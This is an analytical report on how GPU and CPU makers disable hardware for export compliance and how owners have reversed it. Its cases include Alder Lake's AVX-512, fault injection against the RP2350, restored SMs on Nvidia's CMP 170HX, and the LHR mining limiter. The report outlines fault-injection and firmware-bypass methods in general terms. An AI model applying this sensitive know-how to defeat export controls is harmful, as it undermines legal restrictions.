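Intel disabled AVX-512 on its Alder Lake processors, launched in November 2021, first in firmware and then with fuses. AVX-512 is a set of instructions that process 512 bits at a time. The faster cores had circuits for it but the slower cores on the same chip did not, so Intel dropped it to let every core run the same programs. The company told reporters that it would fuse AVX-512 off.

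Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) tested that statement in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* and found it was wrong. With the slower cores switched off, one motherboard's menu offered AVX-512, and the feature worked fully. They concluded that Intel had only hidden the option in the firmware it supplied to motherboard makers, several of which had found it.

In January 2022, Intel used a firmware update to disable AVX-512, but the motherboard maker MSI responded by letting owners switch back to an older version. Intel then began blowing a fuse in new chips to disable the feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Nukes Alder Lake's AVX-512 Support, Now Fuses It Off in Silicon*. Intel confirmed on a support page that some early desktop chips had shipped without the fuse blown. Owners of those chips could keep AVX-512 by staying on old firmware.

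Nobody defeated a fuse in the HD 6950 or Alder Lake cases, and there's no good evidence that anyone did so on the Phenom II. These cases better illustrate what happens when a vendor uses a setting where buyers expect a fuse. The Alder Lake case also shows that what a vendor says about its own fuses can be wrong. That is a reason for caution about the H20, since Nvidia hasn't even said publicly how it disables the SMs.

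### Making a chip misread its fuses

A chip copies its fuse values at start-up and then uses the copy, so the fuses themselves hardly matter if the copy is wrong. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that this copying step is a common target for fault injection, which means disturbing a chip at a precise moment to cause an error. An attacker might do this by briefly lowering the supply voltage, or with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse.

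The RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor for embedded devices), is a good test of this kind of attack because its maker invited people to try. Raspberry Pi launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. Nobody won by the first deadline, so the company doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the January 2025 announcement of the results, describes four valid entries and another attack by a security firm, Hextree.

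Aedan Cullen's entry is the closest parallel to restoring a disabled SM. The RP2350 stores its security settings in antifuses and reads them very early in start-up. It also reads a known value nearby, so that a power fault would show up as a mismatch. Cullen found that a well-timed power fault could make the chip repeat the known value in place of the real settings. The chip then started with debugging access open and with two processor cores that its settings had permanently disabled, even though the antifuses had not changed.

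The other attacks failed or succeeded at different points:

- Marius Muench used a voltage fault to make the chip skip an instruction and run unsigned code.
- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to get unsigned code past the signature check, after grinding away part of the package.
- The security firm IOActive used an ion beam to read the antifuses. Its method could recover only the combined value of two neighbouring cells, and it did not change them.
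- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt values as the chip read them, and separately to get around the memory's access lock.

All of these required physical access to the chip. Some also took a lot of work. Muench described a project of several months with many dead ends. None of the published success rates would translate directly to a GPU, but Raspberry Pi said Hextree's attack on the lock worked with "reasonable reliability".

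The RP2350's detection circuits caught many voltage faults, but Hextree found that enough got through to make an attack feasible. *Security through Transparency*, a later paper by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, stresses that the attacks worked despite dedicated countermeasures. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its detectors worked and of how much a laser attack costs. It could offer settings that blocked Muench's and Hextree's attacks, but it had no fix for Cullen's or Courdesses's on existing chips and expected to need a new chip revision.

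A large GPU might be easier or harder to disturb than a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Until late 2026, one could argue that this kind of attack had never restored a core on a data-centre GPU.

### Restored SMs on an Nvidia data-centre die

In November 2026 Kate published an attack that switched disabled units back on in the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia launched in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. The card uses the GA100, the same die as the A100. It wasn't designed to meet the export thresholds, which didn't exist when it launched, but like the H20, it has a large data-centre die with nearly half its SMs disabled.

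The full GA100 has 128 SMs. The 8 GB version of the card is sold with 70, calculated from its 4,480 shading units (TechPowerUp's term for the small arithmetic units) at 64 per SM. Kate's modified cards had roughly 120 to 126 SMs, depending on the die. A retail A100 has 108 because Nvidia needs a number that nearly every A100 die can reach.

The attack combines two weaknesses. A voltage fault at start-up makes the chip misread some of its settings, including ones that restrict changes to the fuses. Kate could then blow additional fuses, and Nvidia's design allows some of these to relax earlier limits, so the fuses already blown did not need repair. Because the new fuse records are permanent, the modified card keeps its extra SMs when it restarts, even though the fault is temporary.

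An earlier attack on the same card was easier to carry out but did not restore any SMs. In June 2026 Jon Pry of Arizona State University described a flaw in firmware signed by Nvidia. According to KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), software could exploit the flaw to override values taken from the fuses, without anyone opening the card. A benchmark of eight cards unlocked in software, posted to Nvidia's developer forum in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, measured 12.6 teraflops of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is almost exactly what 70 SMs should deliver at the A100's usual clock speed:

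70 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 12.6 teraflops

Kate's 124-SM card measured 22.8 teraflops in the same kind of arithmetic, close to the 22.4 that the formula gives for 124 SMs. The extra SMs were therefore performing calculations, not just being counted by the driver.

The difference is large enough to matter for an export threshold. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, or about 2.9 per SM. At that rate, the TPP would be:

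| GA100 version | SMs | Dense FP16 teraflops | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, unlocked in software | 70 | 202 | about 3,240 |
| Retail A100 | 108 | 312 | 4,992 |
| CMP 170HX with extra fuses blown | 124 | 358 | about 5,730 |

The 70-SM figure agrees with the 200 teraflops that Krohn (2026) gives, in the conference talk *FACEB13D exploit*, for a card unlocked in software. The 124-SM figure is only a calculation. The evidence that the SMs were restored is stronger than the evidence for the card's speed on AI work. Kate's published comparison, 85.9 teraflops against the A100's 72.5, comes from a 16-bit test that does not measure the tensor cores. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, rightly cautions that the claim that the card is faster than an A100 rests on this one benchmark.

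Other people have repeated the attack, with mixed results. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hobbyist who used AI coding tools to reach 126 SMs in just under 15 hours. Some later attempts by other owners worked, while others failed while programming the fuses. Kate recovered the full 80 GB of memory on nine of ten cards, but nobody has published a comparable success rate for SMs.

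Nearly all the disabled SMs were healthy. Nvidia had switched off 58 on each card, and Kate got between 50 and 56 of them working again. This is the best available evidence about the H20's idle SMs, because the two products have a similar share of their dies disabled. It suggests that few of the H20's idle SMs are defective, so defects would do very little to keep its cap in place.

Kate told Nvidia's security team about the flaw before publishing, and says another researcher had found it independently. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a fix. A firmware update probably couldn't fix cards already sold, since the chip reads its fuses before it loads most firmware.

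### The evidence on export parts

Nobody appears to have published a documented case of restored SMs on an A800, H800 or H20. The A800 has the same die as Kate's mining card, so it may well have the same weakness, but there would be less to gain. It already has the same 108 SMs as the A100, and raising that to between 120 and 126 would add 11% to 17%. To meet the 2022 rule, Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and on the H800, the equivalent version of the H100, rather than cutting their core counts.

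The H20 would gain much more from having its disabled units switched back on, but only opinions about whether this is possible have surfaced in English or Chinese. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* wrote that the SMs are fused off and that new firmware can't restore them. That may be right, but the commenter cited no test. The published experiments on the RTX 4090D, described earlier, raised the card's clock speed but left it with 114 SMs.

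Sellers' claims deserve even less trust. KOCPC cites warnings in the Chinese press that some merchants were using the mining-card news to raise prices on cards they had not unlocked or could not. KOCPC also reports that the software attack raised 32-bit performance from 0.39 to 94 teraflops, and calls this a 31-fold increase. A 31-fold increase would give about 12 teraflops, which agrees with the forum benchmark, so 94 is almost certainly a mistake.

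The lack of reports on the H20 is only weak evidence that its fuses are secure. The mining card was on the market for nearly five years before anyone published either attack, and by then hobbyists could buy one second-hand for a few hundred dollars. The H20 is newer, and Mujtaba reported that it cost about $12,000 when Nvidia began taking orders, so few hobbyists will risk damaging one. A company that had unlocked its H20s would also have good reason not to disclose it. The lack of reports on the RTX 4090D is slightly stronger evidence because many enthusiasts own one, although restoring it to 128 SMs would gain them only 12%.

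The H20 uses the GH100 die, which is one generation newer than the GA100. Nvidia may have changed how the newer die reads its fuses, or stopped extra fuses from relaxing a limit, but no public research establishes whether it did either.

The mining card may also help explain the H20's slow tensor cores. Nvidia had slowed certain kinds of arithmetic in the card's working SMs, and Pry's software attack removed much of that restriction without changing the wiring, though 8-bit arithmetic was still restricted in the forum benchmark. Nvidia could therefore slow selected operations through settings, and it seems more likely to have done something similar on the H20 than to have cut connections on every die. If so, the larger part of the H20's cap might be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the smaller part.

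### From one card to thousands

A data centre may not be able to use an attack that works in a laboratory, but labour alone would not be much of an obstacle. The hobbyist's 15 hours included learning how to do it. If a trained technician with purpose-built equipment needed one hour per card, unlocking 10,000 cards would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At $12,000 each, the cards would have cost $120 million, so wages would be a tiny fraction of the total.

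The kind of attack affects how easily it can be used at scale. A software flaw is the easiest, because an operator can exploit it on every card over a network. A fault that changes only the copy of the fuse values, as Cullen's did, has to succeed again every time the chip starts. A data centre would need extra hardware attached to each card, and a failed attempt after a restart would leave that GPU capped. Kate's attack falls in between, because someone has to handle every card, but only once.

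Mistakes are also expensive because a blown fuse can't be restored, whereas an owner who loaded the wrong firmware onto an HD 6950 could put the old version back. If one H20 in twenty were ruined, the loss would come to about $630 for each surviving card. A buyer who badly needed computing power might accept that, but would first have to destroy some cards to develop the method.

Faulty units would be a bigger problem for AI training than they were for games. If 3.3% of unlocked cards produced errors, as in W1zzard's table, about 24% of eight-GPU servers would contain at least one bad card (1 − 0.967^8). GPUs training a model together constantly exchange results, so one card's errors can spread to the rest. The operator could test every card and switch the bad SMs off again, much as the factory does, but would have to build the tests without Nvidia's equipment or records.

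Power use might limit the performance gain even when every SM works. W1zzard's unlocked HD 6950 drew 252 watts with its power limit raised, 27 watts above the card's specification. That may be acceptable in one desktop computer, but a data centre has to power and cool thousands of cards continuously. An operator could stay within the original power limit by running the restored SMs at a lower clock speed, but would keep only part of the added performance.

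## Limiting chip-to-chip links and memory

Nvidia capped the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between GPUs, and since 2025 it has also cut memory bandwidth on some graphics cards. An SM sits entirely on the die, but links and memory channels run from the die through the package and the circuit board to other chips. A vendor can interrupt them at any of these points, and how hard the cap is to undo depends largely on which point it chooses.

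### NVLink on the A800 and H800

A GPU's link bandwidth is a simple product:

Link bandwidth = number of active links × bandwidth of each link

On the A100 and H100, each NVLink connection carries 25 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, or 50 GB/s in total. The A100 has 12 of these connections, which give it 600 GB/s, while the A800 has 400 GB/s. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, describes the lower bandwidth as the only difference between the two chips. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 also gives 400 GB/s.

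Nvidia could have reached 400 GB/s by switching off four of the twelve links or by running all twelve at two-thirds speed. Switching off four seems much more likely, because it doesn't require running any link at an unusual speed.

The 2022 rule would have allowed the A800 two more NVLink connections than the eight it has. The chip's 64 GB/s PCIe connection to the host computer also counted toward the 600 GB/s limit, which brings its total to 464 GB/s. Ten NVLink connections would have brought the total to 564 GB/s, still under the limit, while eleven would have raised it to 614 GB/s. Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained why it chose eight.

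Lenovo Press lists the A100's full compute for the A800, so slower links no longer helped once BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products that month. (Lenovo's table also lists 8,192 arithmetic units, which would mean all 128 SMs on the die. This must be a mistake, because the 32-bit performance in the same table matches the 6,912 units, or 108 SMs, in Nvidia's datasheet.)

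Published figures for the H800 conflict. When the chip appeared in 2023, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters source who put its transfer rate at about half the H100's, and calculated a rate of 300 GB/s. Nvidia said only that the chip complied with the rules. The 300 GB/s figure is half the rate of the H100's PCIe card version, which has 600 GB/s. The SXM version has 18 links and 900 GB/s.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on H800s, gives 400 GB/s for the SXM version. That is 44% of 900 GB/s, which fits "about half" reasonably well. Specification tables usually list 400 GB/s for the PCIe version too, so the 300 GB/s figure was probably calculated from the wrong starting number.

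| Part | NVLink bandwidth | Links at 50 GB/s each | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 12 | |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 8 | 33% |
| H100 PCIe | 600 GB/s | 12 | |
| H800 PCIe | 400 GB/s | 8 | 33% |
| H100 SXM | 900 GB/s | 18 | |
| H800 SXM | 400 GB/s | 8 | 56% |

The link counts for the A800 and H800 assume that the remaining links run at full speed.

A rough calculation shows that the slower links add little time to some kinds of training. Suppose eight GPUs each hold a copy of a model with 7 billion parameters and combine their results after every step. At 16 bits per parameter, the results come to 14 GB. With the common ring method, each GPU must send 1.75 times that amount, or 24.5 GB. Each GPU can send at only the links' one-way speed, so the exchange takes at least 82 milliseconds on the A100 (24.5 GB ÷ 300 GB/s), 54 on the H100 SXM and 123 on the A800 or H800.

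The arithmetic takes much longer than sending data between GPUs. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). If each GPU processes 16,000 tokens per step at 40% of its peak speed, a step takes about 5.4 seconds on an A100 or A800 and 1.7 seconds on an H100 or H800. The slower links lengthen a step by less than 1% on the A800 and by about 4% on the H800.

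The loss is larger if a developer uses tensor parallelism, which splits every layer of a model across several GPUs, because the GPUs then have to exchange data several times per layer. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it trained V3, citing the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. A skilled developer could therefore work around much of the cap without modifying the hardware, which helps explain why BIS abandoned the cap after a year.

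### How the missing links might be held off

Nvidia hasn't published how it limited the links. Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* quotes the company as saying the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. If that is accurate, the limit isn't an ordinary software setting, but it could come from either blown fuses or missing wires.

The link circuits are almost certainly still on the die. According to the same Nvidia statement, the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. The US government had first told Nvidia to get licences for the A100 in late August of that year, so Nvidia had no time to design and manufacture a new die. The A800 probably has four dormant links out of 12, and the H800 SXM ten out of 18.

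What an owner would have to do to get them back depends on where Nvidia interrupted them:

- **On the die.** If fuses mark the links as disabled, an attacker would have to make the chip misread or override those fuses, as with a disabled SM.
- **In the package.** If the wires between the die and the outside of the package are missing, an owner has no practical way to add them.
- **On the circuit board.** If only the board lacks the wiring, the owner could move the GPU to a board that has it.
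- **In firmware.** If firmware leaves the links off at start-up, the cap is as strong as the protection on that firmware.

Nvidia probably disabled something inside the A800's GPU rather than relying on the board alone to limit its links. The PCIe version of the A100 reaches 600 GB/s through three removable bridges, each carrying four links, that join it to a second card. An A800 with two working bridges would have exactly 400 GB/s, but if Nvidia had only supplied one bridge fewer, a buyer could have bought a third.

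If fuses disable the A800's links, an attack like Kate's might re-enable them, since the A800 shares its die with the mining card. Nobody appears to have published an attempt. An owner would also gain less from restoring links than from restoring SMs. A link needs a working port at both ends, so restoring one GPU achieves nothing by itself. In a large server, the links run to separate switch chips, which would also have to accept the extra connections.

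### Memory bandwidth and the RTX 5090D V2

Memory bandwidth follows a similar formula:

Memory bandwidth in GB/s = bus width in bits × data rate in gigabits per second ÷ 8

The bus width is the number of data wires between the GPU and its memory, and the data rate is the speed of each wire. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes.

The A800 shows how much memory bandwidth depends on the data rate of each wire. Nvidia sold versions with 40 GB and 80 GB of HBM, all with a 5,120-bit bus. The 40 GB workstation card has 1.5 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, or about 2.3 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per wire. The 80 GB SXM version has 2.04 TB/s, or about 3.2 Gb/s per wire.

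Graphics cards use a cheaper kind of memory called GDDR. The manufacturer solders the memory chips to the board around the GPU, and each chip normally has its own 32-bit channel. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship consumer card, has 16 chips of 2 GB each, for 32 GB on a 512-bit bus. At 28 gigabits per second per pin, its bandwidth is 512 × 28 ÷ 8, or 1,792 GB/s.

In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2 for China, with 24 GB of memory on a 384-bit bus. The bus is a quarter narrower than the original RTX 5090D's and runs at the same data rate, so bandwidth also falls by a quarter, to 1,344 GB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* infers that Nvidia disabled four memory channels and left four positions on the board empty. This is very likely right, since twelve 2 GB chips give both the stated capacity and bus width, but the article doesn't include a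 teardown.

The TPP threshold doesn't explain the change. The card replaced the original RTX 5090D, which already had a limit on its AI performance, and Tom's Hardware lists the same 2,375 "AI TOPS" for both. Nvidia calculates AI TOPS with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, and sparsity doubles the result. Halving the figure and multiplying by four bits therefore gives the TPP:

TPP = AI TOPS ÷ 2 × 4 = 2 × AI TOPS

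Both cards have a TPP of 4,750, just under the 4,800 limit that the RTX 4090D also had to meet. The ordinary RTX 5090, with 3,352 AI TOPS, has a TPP of about 6,700.

The individual notices of April 2025 are the more likely reason for the V2. Reuters reported in August 2025 that another card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, would have 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, just below a 1.4 TB/s limit that came with the restrictions on the H20. BIS has not published such a limit, which would be stricter than a ban on chips that match the H20's 4.0 TB/s. But it would explain why a card with 1,792 GB/s was replaced by one with 1,344 GB/s and the same compute.

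### The RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5500

In September 2026 Nvidia added a workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500. It has 21,760 CUDA cores (Nvidia's name for the small arithmetic units), 84 GB of memory and 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). It uses the same die as the RTX 5090, the GB202, with 170 of its 192 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) enabled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, it is Nvidia's second card with 84 GB, after the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia made only for China. The two cards have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, so Nvidia probably reused the 6000D's memory design.

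Nvidia doesn't state the Pro 5500's bus width. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists it as 416 bits. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) repeats that number, but Lilly suspects that 416 is a typo for 448.

The other specifications strongly suggest a 448-bit bus. Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) lists a related card with 96 GB of memory and 1,597 GB/s of bandwidth on a 512-bit bus, so each wire runs at just under 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, a 448-bit bus gives about 1,398 GB/s and a 416-bit bus about 1,298 GB/s.

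The card's 84 GB capacity also fits a 448-bit bus. The 96 GB card has 16 memory channels with 6 GB on each, so 14 channels would make 448 bits and 84 GB. Thirteen channels, or 416 bits, would make only 78 GB, and Nvidia would have to mix memory chips of different sizes to reach 84. ServerNews also reports that the card can be split into two separate GPUs with 42 GB each, and 13 channels wouldn't divide evenly between them as 14 would.

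An error like this wouldn't be unusual. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With 72GB VRAM Upgrade* listed a 512-bit bus for the smaller RTX Pro 5000, but Nvidia's datasheet (2026) lists a 384-bit bus.

| Card | Bus width | Data rate (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 512 bits | 28 | 1,792 GB/s | 32 GB |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 384 bits | 28 | 1,344 GB/s | 24 GB |
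| RTX Pro 5000 | 384 bits | 28 | 1,344 GB/s | 48 or 72 GB |
| RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition | 512 bits | 25 | 1,597 GB/s | 96 GB |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 448 bits (inferred) | 25 | 1,398 GB/s | 84 GB |

No AI TOPS figure for the card has surfaced, so its compute is harder to determine. With the RTX 5090's clock speed and full-speed tensor cores, its 170 SMs would give it a TPP of about 6,700, too high for it to be sold in China without a licence or a licence exception. But Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) describes the card as fully compliant with the US restrictions. If that means its TPP is below 4,800, the card must have fewer than 2,400 AI TOPS.

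Nvidia could make the Pro 5500 meet the export limit by running all 170 SMs at no more than about 1.72 GHz, instead of the RTX 5090's 2.41 GHz. But that would slow everything the card does, and Tom's Hardware expects it to perform comparably to the RTX 5090. It seems more likely that Nvidia limited only the tensor cores, as it did on the RTX 5090D. In that case the Pro 5500 probably has about the same 2,375 AI TOPS as the 5090D, and a TPP near 4,750. This is an estimate that an Nvidia datasheet could easily prove wrong.

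The card's status also depends on its being a workstation product. Its die measures 750 square millimetres and its TPP is 4,750, which gives a performance density of 6.3. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall under 3A090.a.

The largest known orders nevertheless come from companies that run huge data centres. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story, reports orders for more than 3 million Pro 5500s, at an average of nearly $12,000 each. According to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Even 5% would be at least 150,000 cards. A buyer's plans don't by themselves change the card's classification, which depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it.

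For text generation, the Pro 5500 is much weaker than an H20. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, so it fits on either. Without special techniques, the GPU must read all 70 GB to produce one token for one user. The H20 can do that at most 57 times per second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the Pro 5500 at most 20 times. Both can serve many users in parallel, but the difference in memory bandwidth remains.

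The Pro 5500 has no NVLink either. It exchanges data with other GPUs over PCIe 5.0 at up to about 128 GB/s in both directions combined, less than a third of the A800's NVLink bandwidth. Unlike the A800, it has no disabled NVLink connections to restore.

### What an owner could restore

The data rate is the easiest part of memory bandwidth to change, because it is a clock setting. The Pro 5500 would reach 1,400 GB/s if its memory ran at 25 gigabits per second, about 0.1% faster than its rated speed. At 28 gigabits per second, it would reach 1,568 GB/s, 12% more. Its memory chips can probably run that fast, since Nvidia rates the memory in the workstation version of the 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 at that speed.

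It is unknown whether the Pro 5500's firmware allows a higher memory clock. HKEPC overclocked the memory of its RTX 4090D, but that was a consumer card, and Nvidia can set different limits on workstation products. The RTX 5090D V2's memory already runs at 28 gigabits per second and would need about 29.2, a 4% overclock, to reach a bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s.

Restoring missing channels is much harder. The RTX 5090D V2 probably has four channels off out of 16, and the Pro 5500 two. Reactivating the four on the V2 would raise its bandwidth by a third, but an owner would need all of the following:

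- memory chips in the empty positions, along with any other missing parts
- a board with wires from those positions to the GPU
- working memory circuits on the die for each channel
- a GPU and firmware that accept the extra channels

Soldering chips onto the board meets only the first requirement. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article about the V2 asked whether owners could re-enable the channels, and another doubted it because Nvidia's signed firmware probably enforces the limit too. Neither had tested it. Some cards might also have faulty memory circuits, because Nvidia can use dies with a bad channel in a cheaper product that has fewer channels. No one seems to have publicly reported restoring a channel on either card.

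Some people cite rebuilt RTX 4090s as evidence that Chinese workshops could undo memory limits. Workshops there sell RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory instead of the original 24 GB, on boards that hold memory chips on both sides. This takes skill, because the workshop has to move a large GPU to another board without damaging it, and the firmware has to recognise the larger memory. The commercial supply of these cards shows that workshops can do this repeatedly.

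The rebuilt cards have more memory capacity but the same number of channels. The RTX 4090 already uses all 12 memory channels on its die, so there are no unused ones to enable. In the 48 GB version, two memory chips share each channel and divide its 32 wires between them. The bus stays at 384 bits, and at the original data rate of 21 gigabits per second per wire, the bandwidth is still 1,008 GB/s.

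Nvidia itself varies memory capacity without changing bandwidth. Its datasheet lists the RTX Pro 5000 with 48 GB or 72 GB of memory, and both versions have a 384-bit bus and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth. Because that card also uses the GB202 die, a workshop might be able to give an RTX 5090D V2 48 GB or more without reactivating any of its four missing channels. The card could then hold larger models, but its memory bandwidth would stay the same.

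Adding memory wouldn't put the V2 over the cap, because neither 3A090 nor the reported bandwidth limit restricts memory capacity. It would still undo part of the disadvantage of the smaller memory, because a large model would fit on fewer cards. A 70 GB model would need at least three of Nvidia's 24 GB cards, and in practice four because each card also needs some working space, but it would fit on two 48 GB cards.

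A workshop has fewer options with HBM than with GDDR. HBM stacks sit inside the package beside the die, on connections far too fine for ordinary soldering, so an owner can't realistically add one that Nvidia left out. But an owner doesn't need to add stacks that are present and merely disabled, which is why Kate could recover the missing memory on most of the mining cards.

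## Limits enforced by firmware and drivers

A vendor can also leave every core, link and memory channel connected and limit the chip's performance in software. This is probably the cheapest method, because the compliant part can use the same die, board and memory as the full product. Nvidia appears to have used it for the RTX 5090D, a graphics card launched in China in January 2025 with as many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) as the ordinary RTX 5090 but 29% less AI performance.

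Performance lost to a software cap is also easier to recover. The slowed units are already running, so the buyer doesn't have to worry about defective SMs or add missing chips or wires. Whether the cap lasts depends on the software and on the checks that stop an owner from replacing it.

### How a chip checks its software

A graphics card stores its start-up firmware, which contains settings such as clock speeds and power limits, in a small memory chip on the board. An owner can rewrite this chip with cheap equipment, so the vendor signs the firmware to stop owners from changing the settings. The vendor calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature that nobody without the key can forge.

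When the card powers on, a small program built permanently into the die recalculates the file's hash and checks it against the signature, using a public key that matches the vendor's secret key. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so a file with an edited power limit fails the check and does not load.

Firmware that passes the signature check runs on controllers inside the GPU. It writes the card's limits into registers and can lock those registers so the host computer can't change them. The driver then starts on the host, identifies the card by its device ID and applies any rules the vendor has written for that model. On some cards, the firmware also checks the driver's signature.

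Firmware and drivers usually limit a chip by lowering its clock speed, its power limit or the rate at which it runs certain instructions. A lower clock speed slows everything the chip does. A lower power limit mostly affects heavy arithmetic, because the chip reduces its clock speed only when it would otherwise draw too much power. Capping instruction rates is the most selective method. For example, a streaming multiprocessor might start one kind of multiplication every 32 clock cycles instead of every cycle, while its other instructions run at full speed.

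A valid signature proves that the vendor approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The file might still have security flaws, lack the limit, or belong to another product. Nvidia also signs the RTX 5090's firmware, for example, so an RTX 5090D needs a further check that the firmware matches its model.

### Constant and triggered limits

Some limits slow every calculation of a certain kind, whatever the program is for, while others take effect only when the driver or firmware detects a particular workload.

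Vendors may favour a triggered limit because other customers keep full performance. But it works only if the software detects the workload, and a programmer may be able to disguise it. Disguising the workload doesn't get around a constant limit, but a programmer can sometimes avoid using the instruction it slows.

Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, has a speed limit that is always on. Its tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in either 16-bit or 32-bit form. AI training normally uses the more accurate 32-bit form, for which Nvidia rates the card at 53.8 teraflops, exactly half its rating for the 16-bit form. The circuits can evidently run faster. In *Unlocking Turing Tensor Cores*, Shen (2026) lifted the limit in software, which raised the card's speed with 32-bit sums on large matrices from 44.4 to 79.9 teraflops.

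The effect on actual training was much smaller. Shen trained five small language models, and the largest, with 75.7 million parameters, trained 11.8% faster. The three smallest gained only 0.3%. By a rough calculation, making matrix multiplication 1.8 times as fast would explain the 11.8% gain if multiplication originally took about 24% of the training time. If it took 80%, as it might in a much larger model, training would speed up by about 55%. Shen tested only one card with one driver version, so other cards might respond differently.

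### The Lite Hash Rate limit

In February 2021, Nvidia was about to launch the RTX 3060, a mid-range graphics card. Cryptocurrency miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so the company added a triggered limit, which it later marketed as Lite Hash Rate (LHR). When the software detected Ethereum mining, it halved the card's mining speed, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. This reduced the speed from about 50 million hashes per second (MH/s) to about 25.

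Nvidia told PC Gamer that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" and described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The driver detected mining, and the firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature, according to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the full mining rate (XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*).

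Within four weeks, Nvidia itself released a driver that removed the limit. On 16 March, bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported that owners were using it to mine at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that driver 470.05, a test version for developers, had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found that other websites already had copies. According to Wccftech, the driver restored the full 50 MH/s on only one card per computer, which made it less useful to large mining operations.

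HotHardware asked how a driver alone could defeat a scheme that was also supposed to rely on the chip and firmware. The signature check probably worked as designed. Nvidia had signed the driver, so the card accepted it. The check protected the limit against other people's drivers but not against a mistake by Nvidia. The release also undermined Nvidia's assurance about older drivers, because one without the limit would now exist.

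Miners later found ways around the limit that didn't depend on this driver. HWCooling reports that changes to mining programs could fool the detection, so the limit never triggered. The driver, firmware and signatures could stay as Nvidia had made them, so firmware protection, however strong, would not have prevented this.

AI workloads would probably be harder for a driver to recognise than Ethereum mining. Every miner had to run the same published calculation so that other computers on the network could check the answer, and that calculation repeatedly read pieces of a dataset of about 4 GB. Even so, programmers could disguise it. AI developers can change the size of the matrices, the number format and the order of the work much more freely. Games also use tensor cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a driver can't treat every matrix multiplication as suspicious.

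Buyers of export-limited cards may also have more resources. HWCooling points out that Chinese institutions could use espionage to obtain an unrestricted driver, whereas the people who defeated LHR mostly wanted to profit from mining.

### The CMP 170HX

While LHR discouraged miners from buying gaming cards, Nvidia also sold cards made for mining. The most powerful was the CMP 170HX, on which Kate later restored disabled SMs. Ethereum mining needs fast memory and integer arithmetic but very little floating-point arithmetic. To keep the card from competing with the far more expensive A100, Nvidia could therefore slow its floating-point instructions without hurting miners.

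In October 2023 a hardware blogger published the first detailed measurements, niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*. The instruction that Nvidia had slowed most was the fused multiply-add (FMA), which calculates a × b + c in one step and appears in nearly all numerical software. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card managed only 0.39 teraflops, slower than a graphics card from 15 years earlier. Its 70 SMs should reach about 12.6 teraflops, so Nvidia seems to have set the rate at exactly one thirty-second:

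12.63 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.395 teraflops

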